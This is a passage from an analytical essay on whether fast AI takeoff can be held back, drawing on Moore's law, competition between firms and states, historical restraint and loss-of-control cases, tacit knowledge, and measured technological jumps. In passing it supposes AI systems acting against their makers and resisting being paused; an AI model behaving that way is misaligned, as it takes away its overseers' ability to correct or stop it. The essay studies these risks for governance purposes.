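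But the early curve was less regular than it looked. Moore plotted only chips that came close to the limit of what was possible, and he found none to include between 1965 and 1968. Mollick thinks the chips of those years would have fallen below the line. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, republished the graph in two magazines in 1977 without explaining how Moore had chosen the points. People also kept changing the law to suit the industry. It began as a claim about the cheapest number of components to put on a chip, and later covered the density of memory chips and the speed of processors.

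Cases where the technology disappointed people also help separate the explanations. In 1975 Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980, because he thought a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, would have used up the gains from clever circuit design by then. The new memories failed because they were sensitive to natural background radiation. The slowdown came almost immediately, and Moore's forecast did not delay it. This counts against any version of the prophecy theory in which expectations alone keep progress going.

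Mollick's most revealing example is the 64K memory chip, which came out around 1980. American manufacturers tried to prepare for the following generation at the same time, and their ambitious designs caused delays. In earlier years the whole industry would have released the 64K chip late. But five Japanese companies had caught up by then, helped by a research programme to which their government contributed a quarter of a billion dollars. They improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips at enormous cost.

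After that, no manufacturer could risk falling behind or pausing for a more ambitious design. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months. The 64K case is hard to reconcile with strict determinism, because the pace depended on who was competing, and equally hard to reconcile with the view that the industry's leaders could have set whatever pace they liked. Dafoe's thesis fits the case better than either view, but it does not explain why the doubling time was 26 months rather than 20 or 40. To explain that, we would need to know how much effort each step took and how fast industries with similar rivalries but less promising materials progressed.

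### Rivalry over AI

An AI company that refuses to use its systems for AI research may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does. Its managers may want to slow down but decide against it, because slowing down alone would mostly help their competitors. Governments that fear a foreign lead are in much the same position. Dafoe's thesis therefore supports step 1 of the takeoff argument, in which AI comes to do AI research. It also supports step 3, because the institutions that are supposed to slow AI down may feel pressure to speed it up.

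The thesis is much less relevant to step 2, because competition can bring more money and computing power into the research loop but cannot guarantee high returns.

Leaders also respond to what they believe will win, and they can be wrong. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and politicians often see technology as transformative, and warns that military historians can slip into the same assumption. Governments could therefore race to build AI systems that bring them less power than they hoped. Competition would eventually disadvantage governments that made this mistake, but perhaps only after they had taken most of the risks.

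The pressure depends heavily on how closely matched the competitors are. A company with a two-year lead could spend several months on safety tests and still be ahead, while a company with a lead of a few weeks could not. Milner and Solstad's index does not measure this well for AI because it tracks how concentrated power is across the whole world. Two leading states could be almost equal, and very afraid of each other, while most countries had little power.

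Selection takes time, because it works through repeated rounds in which some competitors do badly and others learn from them. It may make AI systems safer in everyday use, since companies lose customers if their products behave badly. But it offers little protection against steps 4 and 5, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and people cannot reverse this. A loss of control might happen only once and affect everybody, including the competitors who would otherwise have learned from it. Dafoe's mechanism therefore explains why societies might enter a fast takeoff better than it predicts the outcome.

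Dafoe now works at Google DeepMind, one of the competing companies. He does not take his thesis to mean that people are helpless, and describes his work as an attempt to find ways to avoid the risks of AI.

### Changing the rules of competition

Social shaping theorists can object that competition is an institution. Companies compete under laws on patents, mergers and liability, and people can change these laws. Fierce rivals in the chip industry have also cooperated. The Japanese government persuaded five competing electronics companies to do research together between 1976 and 1979, and the later roadmaps let companies in many countries plan for the same timetable. Perhaps competitors could also agree to a slower timetable.

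An agreement to slow down AI would create different incentives from the chip industry's roadmap. A chipmaker usually gained by following the roadmap, because its suppliers would have the right equipment ready when it was needed. If AI companies agreed to slow down, each could gain by secretly going faster while the others complied, and each would know that the others were tempted to do the same. Such an agreement would need a way to detect and penalize cheating.

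A government can bind all the companies in its country with a single law, so if it enforces the law properly, none of them loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying. States have no comparable authority above them. A government that worries about foreign competitors may refuse to restrain its own companies, even if all of them would welcome restraint. States have sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology, but to do so they had to coordinate with the rivals they feared.

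The weak social claim requires only that the rules of competition could have been different, while the strong claim requires that rivals can reliably agree to change them and keep to the agreement. Milner and Solstad suggest that powerful states find it easier to coordinate when there are fewer of them. An agreement to slow AI down may therefore be easier to reach while only a few countries can build the most advanced systems.

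## Technologies that were held back and technologies that escaped control

Rivals have sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology, and sometimes one government or a small group of scientists has done so alone. Nobody knows how often this has happened, because an abandoned technology leaves much less evidence than a finished one.

### Choosing the cases

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Governments also gave up most of the thirty or so nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Maas listed about 160 possible cases, and noted that many need much more investigation.

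Maas thinks we probably underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that nobody built get less attention than terrible weapons and failed treaties. When historians do find that a state gave up a promising weapon, they may assume in hindsight that it could never have worked.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit social choices with an outcome that engineering could explain. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the tastes of American buyers, who saw petrol cars as more masculine and liked the idea of touring. But the batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which could explain the decline too. A cancelled project is good evidence of restraint only if its supporters could probably have finished it and would have gained something by doing so. Many entries on any long list of cancelled projects will fail this test.

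Commentators also tend to pick the cases that suit them. Maas uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for debates in which one person compares AI to electricity and another responds by comparing it to nuclear weapons. In *No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026), he criticises a common argument for excluding awkward cases, that premodern societies were not truly technological. He considers and rejects five criteria for a truly technological society: its monuments and armies, its lasting art, how well it treated its people, its resilience, and its contribution to the industrial revolution.

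He objects that using monuments makes the argument circular, because if only societies with roads and pyramids count as civilisations, then all civilisations will have built them. Physical remains are also a poor guide to what people achieved. In the second century, the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning burned them down completely. The historian Benjamin Breen uses them to illustrate how much of the past has left no trace.

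The industrial revolution is the most serious reason to draw a line. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technical change follows a more predictable path under capitalism than it did in ancient China or Rome, because economic pressure guides it. Maas replies that scholars still disagree about whether coal, printing, population or culture mattered most, so nobody can say which earlier technologies led towards industry.

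Maas is right that we should not exclude premodern cases in advance, but Heilbroner's point limits what we can learn from them about AI. A society that chose an unusual technology while it had no strong rivals is good evidence for the weak claim that things could have gone differently, but poor evidence that companies and states in close competition could make a similar choice.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

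In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. As far as we know, every laboratory complied, though no law required it.

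The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present, and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that depended on the risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would still put off the most dangerous work. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. It began to relax them a few years later, when the feared harms had not appeared.

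Scientists at Asilomar agreed on rules after a brief pause rather than giving up the technology, which made the pause much easier to accept. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on public money. Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded only in 1976. Berg later wrote that scientists in public institutions had been free to speak out together, and that this would be harder now that so many worked for companies.

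Most of the people who judged the risks at Asilomar also wanted to do the experiments, and they left biological weapons off the agenda. Some of their neighbours were not satisfied, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The next year it allowed the experiments under a local law.

### Human germline editing

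Germline editing changes the genes of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that any resulting child can pass the changes on. In 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using ones that could not develop into babies. That December, an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before the risks were understood and there was broad agreement in society. China's health ministry had forbidden the practice since 2003.

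In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but did not warn the public.

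One determined scientist with fairly ordinary equipment was therefore able to break a rule that almost everyone in his field supported. But his colleagues condemned him, and for years nobody else announced doing the same. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Commercial interest is growing, however, and in 2025 American start-ups were raising money for embryo-editing research.

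Whether this record of one breach in several years counts as a success depends on how much harm a single breach can do. He Jiankui put three children at risk, and the genetic changes he made can spread only to their descendants. With an organism that could spread by itself, the same record would be a disaster.

### Supersonic airliners and Japan's guns

In the 1960s the US government paid most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, which Boeing was to build. Campaigners objected to the sonic booms, and many economists doubted that the aircraft would pay for itself. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop the funding. Two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, and the ban stayed in place until President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025.

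Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner although Britain and France were developing Concorde, so fear of a foreign lead does not always keep a project going. But the United States turned out to have lost very little by the decision, because only fourteen Concordes entered airline service. Congress also had unusually strong control over the project, since Boeing could not continue without public money and one vote was enough to end it.

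Many lists of technological restraint include a much older case from Japan. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, Japanese smiths soon learned to make them, and by the end of the century armies used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin described how Japan's rulers then turned from guns back to the sword. He hoped the nuclear powers could learn from their example.

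Historians of Japan dispute that the country gave up guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ended the civil wars, licensed gunmakers and restricted the movement of guns but never abolished guns, and regional lords kept arsenals. The historian David Howell has shown that guns were also common in villages, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. Armies bought fewer guns mainly because the country was at peace.

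The story still shows that rulers without a serious rival let a weapon stagnate for about two centuries, much as military-economic adaptationism predicts. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the lords rearmed, and by the civil war of 1868 both sides had modern rifles.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Immune systems and predators recognise many of their targets by shape, so they might fail to stop it. No mirror organism exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which Nidhi Kalra and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create one in ten to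 thirty years.

*Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), given to a workshop on mirror life, quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* which warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack by normal life. Scientists took little organised action until December 2024, when a group of 38 raised the alarm (*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, CNRS Le journal). Some of them had worked towards mirror life and decided to stop. According to *Danger in the mirror* (The Biologist), the group does not believe anybody is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria.

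Institutions responded fairly quickly. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment convened an international group to recommend ways to prevent mirror life. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, reports that the World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have published explanations of the danger. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation said in a joint statement that mirror organisms "should never be created".

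The US government went further in July 2026. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), issued through the US health department's emergency preparedness office, prohibits federal funding for several kinds of dangerous research, including creating mirror organisms. The policy does not make research funded from other sources illegal. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet banned the research by law, and that scientists disagreed about a ban at this stage.

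Of these cases, mirror life comes closest to what a pause on dangerous AI would need, because scientists acted before the technology existed and meant the restraint to last. Restraint has been easy so far because nobody makes money from mirror bacteria, and chemists can develop mirror molecules as medicines without making a living cell. It will be harder to maintain if the remaining steps become cheap enough for many laboratories to attempt.

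### The nuclear arms race and the Soviet bioweapons programme

Technologies have escaped control in two ways. In some cases, rivals pushed each other further than any of them wanted to go, although each still commanded its own weapons. In others, machines did things that their operators could not stop in time. Good and Vinge were thinking of the second kind, but rivalry could help to bring it about.

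The nuclear arms race is the classic case of rivalry. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, but it wanted inspections to begin before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Two months later a committee of scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman decided to go ahead with it in January 1950, largely because the Soviet Union might develop one anyway. By the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads.

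Governments later regained some control. They ended most nuclear testing, persuaded many countries not to build a bomb, and reduced the total to roughly 12,000 warheads. No country has used one in war since 1945. But the reductions came four decades after the first proposals, and mostly after the Cold War ended. People survived the delay partly because a warhead does nothing until somebody launches it. If the arguments for a fast takeoff are right, people might not get four decades to correct their first failure with AI.

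The Soviet bioweapons programme shows how badly an agreement can fail when breaches go undetected. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, and the 1972 convention banned such weapons worldwide but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

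A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, twenty years after the convention opened for signature. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that secrecy also made the programme less effective than its size suggests, because it kept scientists from sharing practical skills.

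### The Morris worm and the flash crash

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. He apparently did not mean to do any damage. The program checked whether each machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result to keep it out, so he had it install another copy one time in seven regardless. This was so often that machines filled up with copies and slowed to a halt. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

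Morris soon realised what had happened, and a friend tried to send instructions for stopping the worm. Few people received them in time, because the worm had clogged the network and many administrators had disconnected their machines. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm's code and shared fixes, and most of the network was working again within days. The fixes worked because the worm did not change its methods in response. The US defence research agency then paid for a permanent team to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

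The flash crash of 6 May 2010 took minutes. Share prices were already falling when an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program that sold without regard to price. The program sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which increased trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one fourteen-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their overall holdings.

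American share indices fell by a further 5 or 6 per cent within minutes. Then an automatic mechanism at the Chicago exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and futures prices began to recover. Trading in individual shares stayed chaotic for some minutes longer, and shares in some well-known companies sold for a cent before most prices returned to normal. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but regulators took nearly five months to publish a full account of the crash.

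Donald MacKenzie's study of high-speed trading, *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), explains how such a market came about. The fastest systems respond in less than a millionth of a second, so firms compete over cable length and build chains of microwave towers to save a few thousandths of a second. Politics also shaped this race. In the United States, for example, different agencies regulate shares and futures, and the two trade hundreds of miles apart, which makes a fast link between them so valuable. In an earlier essay on the crash, MacKenzie drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents should be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with no time to intervene.

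Regulators responded by slowing the market down at dangerous moments. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with moving limits on the price of each share. But on 24 August 2015 these circuit breakers halted trading almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what some investment funds were worth.

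The flash crash weakens the idea that people can never control a process too fast for them to follow. People had decided in advance when the machines should stop, so nobody at the exchange had to understand the crash as it happened. This is relevant to step 3 of the takeoff argument, in which progress outruns institutional response. But every futures trade passed through an exchange that could refuse it, a five-second pause cost almost nothing, and no trading program acted to avoid it. An equivalent for AI research would need agreed warning signs, authority over the computers involved, and systems that do not resist being paused.

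### Tacit knowledge and the uninvention of nuclear weapons

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the atomic bomb could be partly uninvented. Explicit knowledge can be written down and will survive in libraries, but tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, survives only if skilled people pass it on through practice, as with riding a bicycle. If nobody designed nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the work of inventing them.

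According to a version of MacKenzie's article in *Knowing Machines*, the physics of the bomb was largely clear by 1943, and some physicists thought the rest would be simple. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and most of their difficulties had been practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

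MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from real tests. One said the programs explained 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction quite good if the actual yield of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

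Countries that obtained a nuclear bomb design or the equipment to make one still could not build a bomb quickly. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the original had taken. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and took several years to master part of it. Iraq bought much of the right equipment in the 1980s but lacked skilled staff and had no working weapon by 1991.

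MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. Most programmes had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can tell how much of the time went on design. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which the first ones did not. They could pick up some of the skills from nuclear power or from work with conventional explosives, and they might settle for a cruder weapon. Countries that already had an atomic bomb usually developed a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, so the need for tacit knowledge may mainly be an obstacle to building the first atomic bomb.

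An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests limits to the argument. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified information. Experts judged their design workable. But the physicists did not have to build the bomb, and most of the trouble at Los Alamos had been in the building.

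Countries could also lose the skill without meaning to. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced designers in the United States at a few dozen at most. Staff told them that during a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, younger designers came to trust their calculations too much. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affects a warhead. After 2000, the United States wanted to refurbish old warheads and found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material used in them. It had kept few records, and most of the people who had made Fogbank had left.

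MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows things down and gives others time to notice. They thought that forgetting would not be enough for disarmament, and that governments would also have to control uranium and plutonium and come to see their interests differently. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) develops this into an account of how countries could dismantle a whole nuclear weapons complex, including its institutions, its skills and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

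### Whether the argument applies to model weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training. Nobody can learn a skill by reading these numbers, so they resemble tacit knowledge in one respect. But anybody who has the weights can copy them in minutes, and the copy will work as well as the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human abilities into machines. Training partly overcomes this barrier, because a model can learn from examples of skilled work even if nobody has written down rules for it.

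Their argument therefore does not apply to a finished model. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta had no way to recall every copy. People could still run a copied model even if everyone forgot how to build one, although they would need suitable computers, and the largest models need a lot of them.

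The argument applies much better to making the next model. The engineers who train the largest systems know from experience why a run fails or which early results to trust. Making advanced chips takes even more practical skill, which only a few companies have. If governments closed the leading laboratories and chip factories for thirty years, restarting them would probably be slow and expensive. Old models would still be available, but they would not improve by themselves unless they could already do the research.

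This last condition is step 1 of the takeoff argument. A model that could do AI research would contain some of the skill that a lab otherwise loses when its staff leave, so anyone who copied the model would gain that skill too. The difficulty of acquiring such skill has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it would slow the spread of AI least when people most needed the time. Chips would become the main thing left to control, as uranium and plutonium are for nuclear weapons.

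### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on six features that could affect how well restraint works. The entries are judgements made with knowledge of the outcomes, so they may understate how strong the incentives were in cases where people held back.

| Case | Number of actors | Visibility of a breach | Incentive to go ahead | Speed of harm | Self-propagation | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
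| **Held back, at least for a time** | | | | | | |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few laboratories | Fairly high, since scientists published | Moderate, mostly scientific credit | Unknown at the time | Feared | Pause easy to end; a release perhaps not |
| Germline editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until a birth | Weak, but growing | Slow, over lifetimes | Only by inheritance | None for the child |
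| US supersonic airliner | One government, one main builder | Very high | Weak without subsidy | Slow | No | High |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | One dominant ruler, many lords | Moderate | Weak in peacetime | Fast in war | No | High |
| Mirror life | Few laboratories so far | Moderate | Weak so far | Uncertain, perhaps fast | Yes | Probably none after release |
| **Escaped control** | | | | | | |
| Nuclear arms race | Two main rivals, later nine states | High for tests, lower for stockpiles | Very strong | Minutes to hours in war | No | Partial for weapons, none for a war |
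| Soviet bioweapons | One state in secret | Very low | Strong | Days to weeks | Some agents | High for the programme, uncertain for an epidemic |
| Morris worm | One student | None before release | Weak | Hours | Yes | High, within days |
| Flash crash | Thousands of traders | High, but hard to interpret | Strong | Minutes | No, but reactions spread | High |
| **For comparison** | | | | | | |
| AI development | Few leading companies, many followers | High for large computing sites, low for internal use | Very strong | Uncertain, perhaps fast | Possible, since software can copy itself | Low for released weights |

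Restraint was most clearly associated with weak incentives. No group held back for more than a few months from a technology that promised great wealth or a decisive military advantage. The incentives to develop AI are strong, closer to those for nuclear weapons than to those for any technology that people held back.

The number of actors matters because any one of them can break a ban. Suppose that each group able to break a ban has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With ten such groups, the ban has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting the year. With 300, the chance is about 5 per cent. Only a few companies can currently build the most advanced AI, which favours restraint. But others follow as chips and methods improve, so an agreement among today's leaders would have to add members over time. The Morris worm shows that incentives hardly matter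 if one careless person can act alone.

The largest AI training runs need data centres that are about as hard to hide as a reactor, so they are easier to detect than biological weapons programmes. But outsiders can see much less of what a company does inside the data centres. A company could use its best system for AI research for months before anybody else knew, much as He Jiankui's patients were pregnant before the world heard of them.

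Timing may matter as much as the factors in the table. Berg and his colleagues acted before there was a biotechnology industry, and the mirror life group acted before there was a mirror cell, so both faced very little technological momentum. Current attempts to restrain AI companies face more, because the companies already have investors, customers and government contracts. Restraint was also easier when its supporters could offer a safer way to get most of the benefits, such as weakened bacteria or mirror molecules. The closest equivalent for AI would be to keep using existing systems while holding back research that makes them better at improving AI.

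We cannot determine from ten or so cases which of these conditions mattered. Six features with only two values each can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. The features are also connected, because a technology unlikely to make much money attracts few laboratories and gives people little reason to cheat.

The sample gives even less support to the strong claim, which requires restraint to work reliably. If the five cases of restraint were a random sample and had all fully succeeded, the true success rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. We would need 59 successes in a row to show that restraint works more than 95 per cent of the time. The real cases are not a random sample, and in one of them He Jiankui had already broken the rule.

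## How often measured technological progress jumps

A discontinuity, or sudden jump, in AI ability would give governments less warning of a fast takeoff. Historical records give a rough idea of how often technologies have made such jumps and how much organised effort preceded them.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for jumps in technological progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines quantities that have been measured over a long period, such as the height of the tallest building, and estimates how fast each had been growing. For each new record, it calculates how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach that level, then subtracts the years that actually passed.

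AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* includes a simple example. Suppose that a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and that a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. For a quantity that had been growing by a steady percentage, the calculation uses logarithms:

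J = (ln m₂ − ln m₁)/g − (t₂ − t₁)

Here J is the size of the jump in years, m₁ and m₂ are the previous record and the new one, t₁ and t₂ are their dates, and g is the yearly growth rate before the jump. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was 10 to 100 years and large if it was at least 100. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend, because a point far from the trend line is not very surprising when the line is based on three scattered points.

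How often progress appears to jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used British warships for comparison. On a linear or exponential trend, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early, but on a curve that allows for the warships' accelerating growth, it was only 11 to 13 years early.

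That curve also pointed to infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. But according to Grace's (2020) summary of the project, it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern, which lost money because too few people wanted to travel on it. An accelerating trend can end abruptly, in this case partly because of a lack of demand.

### How many jumps AI Impacts found

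The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced those 14.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | 8,500 | Egyptian king |
| 1858 | Great Eastern | Size of ships | 400 | Private company |
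| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Private company with government backing |
| 1866 | Second Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Private investors |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of an object | 227 | German military |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft maker, drawn by a newspaper prize |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | 132 | Public authority |
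| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | 7,000 | US government |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | Soviet government |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 | Research laboratories |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contain at least one large and robust jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for jumps and drew on about ninety suggestions of where to find them. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years of records, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress. Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that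 somebody should check.

Two of the trends concern AI, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, whose success at recognising images in 2012 helped start the current boom in neural networks, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because a threshold measured in years of progress at the previous rate is much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. Before 1945, the power of explosives per kilogram doubled about once every 600 years, so a hundred-year jump would have needed only a 12 per cent improvement. For a quantity that doubles every year, a ten-year jump would need a thousandfold improvement. AI could therefore advance too fast for any of the institutions meant to oversee it to keep up, without ever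 producing a discontinuity by this standard.

### Nuclear weapons and the Atlantic telegraph

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would have the same effect as one kilogram of each. Early gunpowder scored about 0.5, and by 1942 the best chemical explosive scored about 1.85. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 scored about 4,500, roughly 2,400 times as much. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 600 years, that increase of a little over eleven doublings would have taken about 6,800 years. Other plausible readings of the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

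Yet the bomb brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, so that measure would probably have shown no jump in 1945. Each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 prices, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. Including the cost of developing the bomb and building the factories raises the bomb's figure to about $111,000 a ton. The comparison is rough, since the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

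The telegraph also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the measure. Until 1858 a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The fastest ships had been gaining about a fifth of a knot a year. The first cable carried a short message at the equivalent of about 455 knots, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump at 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. That figure is for a message of 140 characters. The cable took about sixteen hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

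That cable failed within weeks. Its replacement in 1866 was nearly eighty times faster, but it counts as a smaller jump because the earlier trend by then included the first cable.

### Organisation and funding behind the jumps

Most of the ten events took a large, concentrated effort by a government or a company. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 prices, about 90% of it for factories and nuclear material. But no amount of spending on chemical explosives would have produced a jump as large as the one from nuclear weapons. AI Impacts attributes the size of that jump mainly to atomic nuclei holding far more energy than chemical bonds.

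The Atlantic cable depended more on one man, a retired paper manufacturer named Cyrus Field. His company had backing from the American and British governments when it began laying cable in 1857, according to The Durango Herald. After the 1858 cable failed, the public lost confidence, and Field could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. American Heritage's *Time Machine* (2025) dates the final success to thirteen years after he began. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication years earlier, but that it hardly affected the size of the jump, because the first cable would have been far faster than a ship whenever it came.

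The record speed for crossing the Atlantic rose about fourfold in 1919, when an aircraft finally had the range to make the flight. The jump followed sixteen years of ordinary progress in the speed and range of aircraft, which the record did not show because it counted only completed crossings. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but only for hundreds of feet. Grace points out that somebody watching the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that intercontinental missiles produced.

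However, heavy funding does not always lead to jumps. Governments spent large sums on particle accelerators, but their energy never jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once. The superconductor of 1987, by contrast, came out of basic research. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that became superconducting at around 30 kelvin, about the limit that theory was thought to allow, and a related material soon did so at more than 90 kelvin.

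These records suggest that people can change the date of a jump. We can't tell from them whether people could have prevented one, because they include only technologies that somebody built. If Field had given up, somebody else might have laid a cable in 1870 or 1890, and AI Impacts would have recorded a jump in either case. We also can't infer much about the next jump from the size of past ones, which depended on what each new technology happened to make possible.

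### Discoveries in 2026

In *Q* (2026), an August research note from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine whether AI has accelerated discovery as a whole. They collected public records in three fields and looked for a change in slope around January 2026.

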